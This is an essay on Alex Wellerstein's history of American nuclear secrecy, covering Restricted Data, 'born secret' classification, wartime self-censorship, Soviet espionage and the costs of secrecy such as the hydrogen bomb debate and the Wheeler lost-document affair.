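# Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy and its use in debates about AI secrecy

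## Who is Alex Wellerstein, and what is his history of nuclear secrecy about?

Alex Wellerstein is an American historian of science who studies nuclear weapons and efforts to control knowledge about them. He teaches at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey. His first book, *Restricted Data: The History of Nuclear Secrecy in the United States* (2021), covers the period from the late 1930s, when physicists first saw that an atomic bomb might be possible, to the early twenty-first century.

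The book grew out of Wellerstein's 2010 Harvard dissertation on nuclear secrecy from 1939 to 2008. Many people know him better for NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a nuclear explosion would do to a place the user chooses. AI safety researchers had sought him out by 2014, when Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, questioned him about the physicist Leo Szilard for MIRI, an AI safety institute.

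Wellerstein has never held or wanted a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified material. Access brings official duties that get in the way of publishing, he explains in *About me*. He told D'Agostino (2021), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he sees no value in knowing something he cannot share. He admits that staying outside leaves gaps in his story, and it also means he cannot check his conclusions against the files that are still closed. Even so, he has had plenty of documents to work with. Many old files remain closed only because nobody has reviewed them, and a request under the Freedom of Information Act can start the review. An agency once sent him two copies of the same classification guide, which two officials had blacked out slightly differently. By laying one copy over the other, he could sometimes read the whole text.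 Most of what he uncovered this way was dull technical detail.

### A regime that people built

Wellerstein's central claim is that people made nuclear secrecy, argued over it and changed it. He stated it most plainly in his reply to four reviews of the book, which H-Diplo, a scholarly network for diplomatic history, published in Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-11* (2023). He complained there that most discussions of the subject treat secrecy as something that comes from the weapons themselves and then stays the same. He prefers to speak of a secrecy regime, which the book defines as "a bundle of thoughts, activities, and organizations that try to make secrecy 'real'". The regime sorts people into those who know a thing and those who do not.

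In the reply, Wellerstein describes three components of secrecy. The first is thoughts, or "rhetoric", meaning the fears and goals that make people want to keep something secret. The second is activities, or "practices", meaning what people do to keep it secret. His list for the wartime bomb project includes fences, oaths, code names, press censorship, deliberate misinformation and a budget that Congress could not see. Another practice was compartmentalization, which gave workers only the information their tasks required. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, used coloured badges for this, which Inference (2021) describes from the book. Guards wore yellow badges, which let them enter the technical area but not learn anything classified. Clerks wore blue and could know names and schedules, while technicians and secretaries wore red and could know a great deal about their own jobs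 but nothing beyond them. The third component is the institutions that standardise these practices, punish lapses and keep the system going.

On Wellerstein's account, nobody can decide whether a fact should be secret until somebody has said whom it is to be kept from, for what purpose, and by what means. Judging how dangerous the fact is does not settle the question. The purposes of nuclear secrecy changed over time. During the war alone, scientists and officials wanted to keep German physicists from thinking about chain reactions, keep Congress from cancelling the project, and take Japan by surprise. Later the reason for secrecy was the Soviet Union, and after that smaller states and terrorists. A practice that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. For example, a hidden budget kept Congress from learning about the project but was no use against a spy inside the laboratory.

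The opposing view is that the technology dictates its own politics. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, argued in 1980 that the bomb is a special case, which requires rigid authority wherever it exists. Wellerstein grants that the bomb brings some politics with it, but answers that the form has varied from one setting to another and that people have never agreed on what the bomb requires. The historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, writing in the roundtable, add that the first decisions for secrecy came before anyone knew that a bomb would work, so the weapon itself cannot have forced them. That argument is a little quick, since a feared weapon can drive policy as well as a real one. But it does emphasize what people feared and assumed, as Wellerstein wants to do.

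Wellerstein also stresses how few people built the system. He told D'Agostino that about three people probably wrote and proofread the central clause of the nuclear secrecy law, and that about seven set the guidelines for the classification system. Chance also played a part. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, the legal category might never have existed if General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while a congressional committee was working on the bill. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, is more careful and treats Groves's role as credible speculation where the archival record ends. This history removes one defence of the rules, that no others were possible, but it doesn't show that the rules were bad.

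### Three periods

The book has three parts, whose dates overlap. The first covers 1939 to 1945, a time of improvisation. Szilard and a few colleagues tried to persuade fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. The government then took over, and the army's Manhattan Project built the bomb under Groves's rules. The part ends with the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project that the government released days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its sponsors meant it partly to mark the limits of what people could safely discuss. Wellerstein concludes that disclosure "could be a form of control as well".

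From 1944 to 1969, the emergency measures became a permanent system. This period included the Atomic Energy Act and the failed reforms of David Lilienthal, first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. It also included the first Soviet bomb test, the arrest of the spy Klaus Fuchs, the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, the hearing through which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. Officials tried to separate dangerous knowledge about weapons from safe knowledge about everything else, but, as Wilson notes, the boundary kept shifting.

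The challenges to nuclear secrecy begin in the 1960s. Companies and foreign governments wanted centrifuges for enriching uranium, entrepreneurs wanted to produce fusion with lasers, and officials began to worry about terrorists with home-made bombs. Activists set out to uncover secrets, most famously in the 1979 court fight over an article on the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Wellerstein's history ends with the large declassifications of the 1990s, under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, and the return of caution after them.

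### Restricted Data and "born secret"

Older American laws, such as the Espionage Act of 1917, dealt with particular military secrets. With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress instead created a legal category, Restricted Data, that covered a whole field of knowledge, and put the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of it. Wellerstein quotes the definition in *About the blog*. The category includes "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as all data on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb) and on using that material to generate power. It excludes only data that the Commission "from time to time determines may be published" without harm to the common defense and security. Shapin (2021) reports in *Loose Talk* that anyone who passed on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or to give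 a foreign nation an advantage, faced life imprisonment or death.

Congress's definition of Restricted Data covers "all" data on its subject, regardless of who created the data or whether an official thinks it dangerous. On a plain reading, a university physicist who works out a weapon design from published papers therefore produces Restricted Data at the moment of working it out. This reading later became known as "born secret".

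Under ordinary classification, information is not secret until an official decides that it should be and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Restricted Data is secret from the start, without any such decision, and stays secret until an official releases it.

Congress revised the Act in 1954, as Eisenhower was promoting nuclear power at home and among allies. Shapin judges the changes to Restricted Data to have been modest. The category survived, and exchange with other countries, especially Britain, became easier, though still under many conditions. As private industry entered the field, the old wording left it unclear whether a company that had never seen government data could create Restricted Data of its own, and whether a foreign company could. Shapin finds the official answers ad hoc and ultimately incoherent. The system also includes Formerly Restricted Data, which is still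 classified despite its name. It holds weapons information that officials have moved out of Restricted Data, usually so that the military can use it more easily.

Applying the law to private citizens was awkward from the start. After the war, physicists with no link to the project began to publish articles on how an atomic bomb works. If the Commission censored one, it confirmed that the article contained real secrets, and if it approved one, it seemed to vouch for the contents. It settled on "no comment". The power over private work has nonetheless stayed in use: the Federation of American Scientists, in a review of the book, gives 2001 as the latest occasion and calls the policy constitutionally questionable. The *Progressive* case might have tested it, but the government dropped the suit. (Jonathan Hunt, one of the roundtable's reviewers, writes that an appeals court struck the category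 down; it did not.)

### What Wellerstein would keep secret

Wellerstein does not want to publish everything. Shapin quotes him, without naming the occasion, as saying that ending all nuclear secrecy tomorrow would not make the world "measurably" more dangerous. He is more guarded in his book, which is a better guide to his considered view. He writes there about whether nuclear secrecy works: "I still don't know, and I am not sure I ever will".

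Wellerstein thinks the secrecy system overrates written information and hides far too much of it, but he defends the reasoning behind most single decisions. He gave D'Agostino the example of an official who could release one technical fact tomorrow. The benefit would probably be small, perhaps some help to solid state physics. At worst, the fact would help a hostile state or a terrorist, and nobody could take it back. So the official waits a few years, which Wellerstein says "isn't bad logic". But when thousands of officials reason this way for decades, he argues, they build up a "swollen collection of secrets", most of them unimportant. Citizens and even scholars conclude that nuclear policy is not theirs to discuss, and a very small number of people decide matters that affect hundreds of millions. If he is right, examining each secret more carefully will not solve the problem, because the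 harm comes from the accumulation of decisions that can each seem reasonable.

His remedies are small by comparison. Officials could explain their refusals better, though he acknowledges that a full explanation would often reveal the secret. They could talk regularly with historians, university scientists and people who live near weapons plants, as they did in the 1990s. The National Archives could get more money to handle requests. He is wary of the activists who opposed secrecy itself. He observes in the roundtable that they often agreed some things should stay secret, and believed that only they had the wisdom to decide which.

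### What the reviewers disputed

Reviewers admired the research but criticized what Wellerstein did with it. Lebovic and Mistry wanted him to judge whether secrecy works. They write in the roundtable that, after so many years on the subject, he "more or less throws up his hands" over the question. He answers that he was not trying to promote a policy, and that the longer he spent considering the censors' point of view, the fewer simple answers he could see to their problems.

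Others thought Wellerstein was too lenient towards the censors. The historian Michael Falcone accepts that the secrecy regime was weaker and more confused than its reputation, but points out that it still helped to send Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to their deaths for espionage, disgrace Oppenheimer and hound gay scientists out of their jobs. Wellerstein agrees. He found such outcomes hard to separate from everything else going on at the time, and thought that many writers had already covered the harms of secrecy, while few had described the system from within. That is a fair choice, but it means the book is not a full account of the damage. Hunt made nearly the opposite complaint, that Wellerstein is unkind to Lilienthal, a reformer under attack from a suspicious Congress. Wellerstein replied that he is much closer in outlook to Lilienthal than to Lewis Strauss, the later chairman who favoured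 tight control, and that Lilienthal's failure interests him because "it is hard to do the expansive and risky things".

Reviewers also commented on the book's balance. Roebke estimates that nearly three quarters of it covers the years from the discovery of fission to 1954. Wellerstein defends this emphasis on the grounds that early choices fix the later options and that internal documents grow scarcer closer to the present. Conner (2023), in *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*, regrets that Wellerstein says so little about WikiLeaks and Edward Snowden. The Federation of American Scientists reviewer, who saw O'Leary's declassifications up close, finds the book's treatment of them cursory. The reviewer concludes from them that an agency head who believes in openness can shift a system that Wellerstein calls "sticky", but concedes that O'Leary's successors went back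 to the old habits.

Lebovic and Mistry's other objection, and the most fundamental, is that Wellerstein assumes international control of atomic energy could not have worked, and dwells on the failings of its best-known advocate, the physicist Niels Bohr. Some scientists and officials in the 1940s hoped for such control, which might have made national secrecy unnecessary. Wellerstein does not address this objection in his reply. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who introduced the roundtable, answers that Stalin's government would very probably have refused, and that the Soviet bomb's designers were loyal to it. She may well be right about the Soviet government, but because Wellerstein insists that secrecy was a human choice, he should have examined the main alternative more closely.

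## Did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Wellerstein declined to say whether nuclear secrecy works. But historians now know enough about several episodes to examine what people withheld, from whom, and whether the secrecy delayed anyone.

### Szilard's campaign

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, a refugee from Nazi Germany, wanted physicists to keep such results among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), an article Wellerstein recommends, reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a cautious scientist should play down an unlikely danger, but Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he thought "the conservative thing was to assume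 that it would happen".

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, and told him to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

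Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and Weart also lists more practical reasons. The French could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5).

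The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government and three German scientists to write to theirs. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously". But silence might not have held the governments back for long, because *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how people reacted to the discovery, found that the prospect of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939.

A second attempt to keep fission research unpublished went better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. He also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The government would do nothing, and an admiral told the scientists to censor themselves if they felt the need. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them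 to send papers on fission to a committee. The committee circulated the papers by post and approved the harmless ones. It held the rest, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered for a different reason. He told Grace that the first attempt failed as censorship but got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Civilian officials and then the army took over this practice. Almost everyone involved expected it to end soon after the war.

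### Graphite, plutonium and the German project

The best evidence that withholding papers mattered concerns graphite. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The candidates were graphite, a cheap form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he withheld the result when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked as well. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured absorption in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite would not work, which seems to have been a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected. The Germans relied on heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's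 figure might have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked Bothe's work against a modern computer simulation and found no major mistake. Physicists express an atom's chance of absorbing a neutron as an area, here in millibarns. Bothe got 9.2 millibarns for his graphite, and the corrected value is 7.7. Much of the excess over pure carbon came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The impurities in his graphite were equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American graphites that Fermi tested. The Americans also had trouble, but they succeeded in 1942 because a Pennsylvania oil company made unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for good graphite, and because the project could claim priority over every other customer. Germany's imports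 of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was desperate for coke of any kind.

The number itself was not new to the Germans either. Werner Heisenberg, their leading theorist, had predicted about 3 millibarns for pure carbon in 1939, the same figure Fermi reached in 1940, partly through errors of his own. If Fermi had published, they would have learned that Heisenberg was right and that impurities were to blame. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, worked out boron's role in April 1941, so Fermi's silence may have delayed Germany by a year on this point. Park and colleagues argue convincingly that a graphite reactor was not feasible for Germany in 1942, but a search for cleaner coke in 1940 would have started from a better position. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small amount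 of purer material in 1940.

Plutonium offers a better test because the secret got out. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that should also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back. But on 15 June, before Breit's system was in place, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of this process without realising that it mattered for bombs. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) shows that German physicists read the letter and saw the connection. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg, had been thinking about a bomb made from a neighbouring element, and learned from the letter that he had the wrong one. The German army's review of February 1942 praised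 the prospect of such an explosive, but its technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, show that nobody had done anything about it.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its wartime uranium project cost about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) sensibly concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans in expectation, but that this may have made little difference, since they were far behind for other reasons.

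The German case offers a better argument for secrecy than the one about graphite, although Popp and colleagues do not make it. They think the greatest obstacle in Germany was the lack of anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Two refugee physicists wrote this short paper in Britain in March 1940 to explain how a bomb could work if it were made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The British kept it secret. If a copy had reached Berlin that spring, the army would have had something to base a decision on. But Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days to write it, and Heisenberg's colleagues were capable of the same calculation, though they seem never to have tried it.

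### Flerov and the missing papers

Censorship of this kind leaves a gap that a rival can notice. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, looked through recent foreign journals during the war and found nothing about fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. A Moscow newspaper first printed the whole letter in 1988, according to Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. The censorship was hardly hidden, since TIME told its wartime readers about the "voluntary censorship" of American science and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

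The evidence doesn't show that secrecy gave the Soviet Union its bomb. Flerov had already been pressing for nuclear research and had failed to persuade colleagues or officials. The New York Review of Books's review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb leaves it unclear whether Flerov's letter made a difference by itself, and Soviet spies were by then sending much better information.

Continued publication could also suggest that a country had no major bomb project. German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by scientists whom any bomb project would have needed. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls reviewed the early papers and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Popp and colleagues also cite a March 1944 letter in which Oppenheimer discussed an openly published German paper on uranium. At face value, the paper showed how far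 behind the Germans were, but he warned that the ignorance in it might be feigned. A government can therefore better hide a project if its scientists keep publishing on some subject.

### The Manhattan Project

Groves's rules kept most workers from knowing what they were building. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, and guesses that perhaps 1 per cent of the employees knew before Hiroshima that they were making an atomic weapon. A worker who watched a dial at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, could repeat everything he knew without revealing the plant's purpose.

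Compartmentalization was weakest where the knowledge was most valuable. Oppenheimer told Groves that scientists could not solve problems unless they talked across their specialities, and he got his way. Los Alamos held a regular colloquium where anyone with a white badge, the highest grade, could hear about the whole design. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information about the bomb's design, though Shapin notes that he seems to have known little about making plutonium. When the British arrested Fuchs in 1950, Lilienthal, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, observed that he had been "in the middle" of things.

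Officials counted more than 1,500 wartime leaks, a number that mostly reflects how closely security officers listened. A physicist who chooses what to copy and can answer questions about it reveals far more than a rumour in a bar or a careless line in a newspaper, which means little to someone who cannot connect it to anything else. Groves worried more about the gossip. He knew that some of his scientists had communist connections, but he did not equate left-wing views with disloyalty, and he believed that strict political tests would exclude people he needed.

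The public and Congress were easier to keep out than Soviet intelligence. Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told about the bomb, and Vice-President Truman learned the secret only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. Few people in Congress knew there was anything to ask about, and officials could refuse those who did ask. Soviet intelligence was looking for the secret, had money and couriers, and could appeal to people inside the laboratories who wanted to help. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam that America had a terrible new weapon, Stalin showed little surprise, probably because he already knew from Fuchs.

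Soviet spies gathered a large amount of material. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote that he was reading a new batch of about 3,000 pages. Another Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages in the security service's safes after the war. According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, Anatoli Yatskov, who had run agents in New York, said in 1992 that the FBI had uncovered at most half of his network. That figure deserves some caution, because Yatskov had reason to boast and the letter defends the disputed memoirs of another Soviet spymaster.

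Kurchatov could not simply build what the stolen papers described, because the Americans might have planted false ones. Soviet physicists used to say that he compared his theorists' results with the documents in his safe and, if the two disagreed, sent the theorists away to try again. If the story is true, espionage helped the Soviets avoid mistakes more than it reduced their work.

### The Smyth Report

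After the bombing of Hiroshima, everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Within days the government published Henry Smyth's history of the project. Groves had ordered it because he expected to have to account for the project's spending, according to Inference. The officials who approved it judged that everything in it was already known to specialists, bound to come out soon, or of little use to a country trying to build a bomb.

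*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains the basic physics of chain reactions and the main methods of making bomb material. It also mentions that an early government committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to measure neutron absorption. Pegram had asked Fermi to keep the result of such a measurement secret. The book leaves out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. It had sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it closely in translation. Many American project scientists first learned from it what other divisions had been doing.

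Project scientists could repeat what was in Smyth's book, but had to treat whatever it omitted as still secret. A committee under the physicist Richard Tolman then wrote the first formal guide to declassification. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement sent to the *Physical Review* that the army wished to relax its wartime restrictions where it could do so safely. The journal published the report of plutonium's discovery that year, five years late and with cuts.

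It is hard to say how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. A rival that knows which methods worked can avoid paying for those that did not, which may help it more than any single formula. But Soviet scientists already had much of this information from their spies, so the report probably helped countries without such spies instead.

### Hydrogen bombs and centrifuges

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and ignite separate fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Wellerstein remarks that someone could have given it away on the back of a napkin. The government guarded its work on the bomb fiercely but clumsily. In 1949 a senator calling for more secrecy told a television audience that American scientists were working on a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret account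 of the design on an overnight train, and agents who took the sleeping car apart never found it.

Fuchs cannot have passed on the Teller–Ulam design for the hydrogen bomb, because he was in prison before anyone thought of it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this kind in 1955, and Britain tested one in 1957. China took less than three years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, while France took eight. Both faced the same American secrecy, so something other than secrecy must account for much of the difference. Wellerstein notes that the design, the great secret of the Cold War, now appears in children's encyclopaedias.

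Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards, spread in a messier way. Groves dropped them in late 1943. Germany tried a type invented by the American physicist Jesse Beams but never got past experiments. After the war the Soviet Union put Gernot Zippe, a captured Austrian, to work on centrifuges with an outdated machine and literature, and he designed a far more efficient one. The Soviets let him go in 1956. At a meeting in Holland a year later, he saw that his machine was better than anything on show, and he joined the Western industry.

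American officials tried to contain centrifuge technology by giving Britain Restricted Data on it, on condition that Britain not sell its own machines without American consent. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, complained in his diary that Britain was "tied hand and foot". The arrangement gave Washington some influence over Britain but no control over what Zippe knew. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the British–Dutch–German enrichment company. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, whose machines descend from Zippe's design, and to Libya and North Korea.

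### Materials, industry and skill

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent roughly $2 billion on the atomic bomb. About $1.2 billion went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and about $390 million to the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, cost about $74 million, less than 4 per cent of the total. At its peak Oak Ridge used almost 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Popp and colleagues conclude from such figures that wartime Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, whatever its physicists knew.

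Vannevar Bush, who had organised the wartime research, told Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in the details of construction and manufacturing processes. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed international control of uranium and the plants that process it, after which knowledge could be shared widely. Congress instead chose to guard information, and wrote a law so broad that it could make a private citizen's idea secret as soon as they thought of it. Wellerstein sides with those who wanted to control materials, since mines and factories are much harder to hide than facts. He does not think this would have been simple, because countries would have had to agree to it.

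Making nuclear weapons also takes practical skill, which is hard to learn from papers. Plutonium takes six solid forms as it heats up, and metallurgists at Los Alamos had to learn by trial and error to stabilise it with gallium. The British, Dutch and Germans needed many years of work on materials to make centrifuges economical, even with Zippe's design. In the mid-1970s a Princeton undergraduate became famous for drawing up a bomb design from public sources, but the physicist Hans Bethe dismissed the design as worthless.

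Still, information affects how hard it is to obtain the materials. A good centrifuge design makes bomb material cheaper to produce and the plant easier to hide, so a secret about production can be worth more than a secret about the bomb itself. If secrecy slowed anyone after 1950, it probably did so by protecting production methods, in combination with export controls on special parts.

### Failing and buying time

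Harris (2021), in *How nuclear information has been hidden*, takes from Wellerstein's book the lesson that knowledge, once created, is very hard to keep secret. That is true of most of the secrets described above, but a secret that eventually gets out may still have delayed a rival. A historian can show that secrecy failed just by showing that the rival found out, but showing a delay requires establishing when the rival would otherwise have learned the fact and whether the lack of it was holding up the rival's project.

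The effect of secrecy is easier to judge for Germany than for the Soviet Union. Captured reports suggest that the German project was held up by the lack of a decision and of materials. After the war, many American scientists, who did not know about Klaus Fuchs's spying, thought that other countries might have the bomb within about five years. The Soviet Union tested one after four. Espionage may have saved the Soviets a year, or the scientists' estimate may have been slightly off. Shapin thinks that both the Soviet Union and China could have built the bomb without spies.

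The dates are better evidence than the forecast. Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb by the summer of 1945, but the first Soviet test did not come until August 1949. The Soviet Union spent those four years mainly on finding uranium and building the reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. If Kurchatov's physicists could have worked out implosion for themselves in that time, perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb very little. Soviet records of what the designers solved without help, and of when the plutonium was ready, could settle the question.

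Secrecy's effect is even harder to judge in countries that never built a bomb. Secrecy may have discouraged some of them, but treaties, alliances, export controls, expense or a lack of interest could also explain why they never built one. Wellerstein thinks sensitive information mattered less than export controls and diplomacy. The best test of his view would be governments that wanted a bomb and had the material for one but could not work out a design.

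## What did nuclear secrecy cost, and why was it hard to undo?

The harms of nuclear secrecy are easier to document than its benefits because they fell mainly on Americans: officials who lacked information, people under suspicion, and companies and magazines with no link to the weapons programme.

### The stockpile and the hydrogen bomb debate

In 1947 the United States had so few atomic bombs that the number was one of its most closely guarded secrets. Wellerstein recounts in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that Lilienthal left the number out of a document he was presenting to President Truman and recited it from memory. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a forum essay based partly on the work of the historian David Rosenberg, claims that Truman and his senior officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the stockpile as it grew.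 That seems too strong for Truman, who had heard at least one figure from Lilienthal, but most of the people who made policy about the bomb apparently had no idea how many there were.

In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, wanted to know the numbers, types and locations of US nuclear weapons. The law entitled its members to ask, but according to Roebke, Secretary of Defense George Marshall had already refused them on security grounds. Marshall had some reason to worry, because at most one policeman guarded the committee's vault. But without this information, the members could hardly judge the programme.

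According to the forum essay, secrecy also led to bad war plans. Military services and agencies planned separately, and planners in the 1950s had no stated war aims they could use to work out how many weapons were enough. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the air force's nuclear bombers, did not share its intelligence, so it could easily dismiss outside analysts who criticised its plans. By 1960 the arsenal had grown from about 1,000 weapons to 18,000. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason. Wellerstein has attributed the growth to organisational, technical and strategic factors, and rival services would have wanted more bombs even if they had shared their files.

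The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb shows more directly how secrecy limited debate. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against developing it. James Conant and others warned that there was no inherent limit to its destructive power, and Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing". The government kept the advisers' report secret until 1974. Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950. In *Born Secret* (1981), DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues argue that a public debate might have delayed this decision and that the government missed a chance to seek an international ban. They point out that silence could have kept the idea from the Soviet Union only if Soviet physicists could not think of it themselves.

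Wellerstein is less hopeful about public debate. He writes, in a passage Falcone quotes in the roundtable, that once people knew of the project "there was hardly any position" Truman could take except to approve it. He may be right, but the public that wanted the bomb had not been able to read the advisers' objections.

Truman also secretly ordered the Commission to restrict what scientists connected with it said about the hydrogen bomb. Commentators later blamed the Commission for this "gag order", but Wellerstein found from its internal records that the Commission thought the order unworkable and tried to overturn it. The best-known result came that spring, when the Commission had passages removed from a *Scientific American* article by Hans Bethe, who had worked at Los Alamos, and had thousands of copies burned. Wellerstein (2015), in *H-bomb headaches*, compared the published article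 with Bethe's draft and found the deletions "extremely banal". One concerned a basic point that Louis Ridenour, a physicist outside the programme, had made in the same magazine a month earlier.

The Commission treated the two men differently because Ridenour could only guess, whereas a foreign reader might take the same words from Bethe as a report on what Los Alamos had found. Afterward, the Commission gave up trying to monitor private speech and concentrated on its own scientists. The rule was workable, but it put the tightest limits on the people who knew most about the hydrogen bomb. It came too late to affect Truman's decision in January, but it made it harder for anyone to argue for reversing that decision.

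### John Wheeler's train journey

The document that John Wheeler lost in 1953 came out of the same quarrel. William Borden, the Joint Committee's chief of staff, suspected that Oppenheimer and the Commission had neglected the hydrogen bomb or even sabotaged it. To prove this, he and his assistants compiled a 91-page secret history that combined information compartmentalization was supposed to keep apart. Wheeler, who ran a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton and resented those who had opposed the weapon, agreed to check six pages on the central technical idea. Wellerstein (2019) explains in *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* that Borden's staff classified the extract only as Secret, which allowed it to go by registered mail. A Top Secret document would have needed an armed guard.

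On the evening of 6 January Wheeler boarded a sleeping car from Philadelphia to Washington. He read the pages in his berth and, as he recalled, put them in a white envelope inside a larger manila one. He slept with his suitcase wedged between himself and the wall. In the morning he took the manila envelope into a toilet stall, pushed it behind some pipes and left without it. By the time he remembered, another man was in the stall. Wheeler climbed onto a washstand to watch him through a grate, then rushed in and recovered the envelope. When he opened it about half an hour later, the white envelope was gone.

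Borden, in a panic, called the FBI. Agents dismantled the railway car and asked track inspectors to search the line. The agents showed Wheeler photographs of people who had attended rallies for the Rosenbergs, in case he recognised someone from the washroom. They repeatedly questioned Robert Jones, the Black porter. Wellerstein thinks they suspected him at once because of his race, his job and his closeness to the missing pages. The FBI eventually decided that Wheeler had probably failed to put the pages back and that somebody had thrown them out with the rubbish, but it never found proof.

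President Eisenhower was furious, and the Joint Committee dismissed Borden. Wheeler received only a reprimand. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal at the Commission, told the committee that Wheeler was "a very valuable man" and that the government still wanted him in the programme. Borden came to suspect that Oppenheimer had somehow arranged the loss. In November he wrote to the head of the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. He had no new evidence, but Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, used the letter to begin the process that stripped Oppenheimer of his clearance.

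Wellerstein says that six missing pages started the Oppenheimer affair. This slightly overstates their role, since Borden and Strauss had both been hostile to Oppenheimer for years. But Borden lost his job with the committee because of the missing pages, and he could not have sent his letter accusing Oppenheimer while he still worked there.

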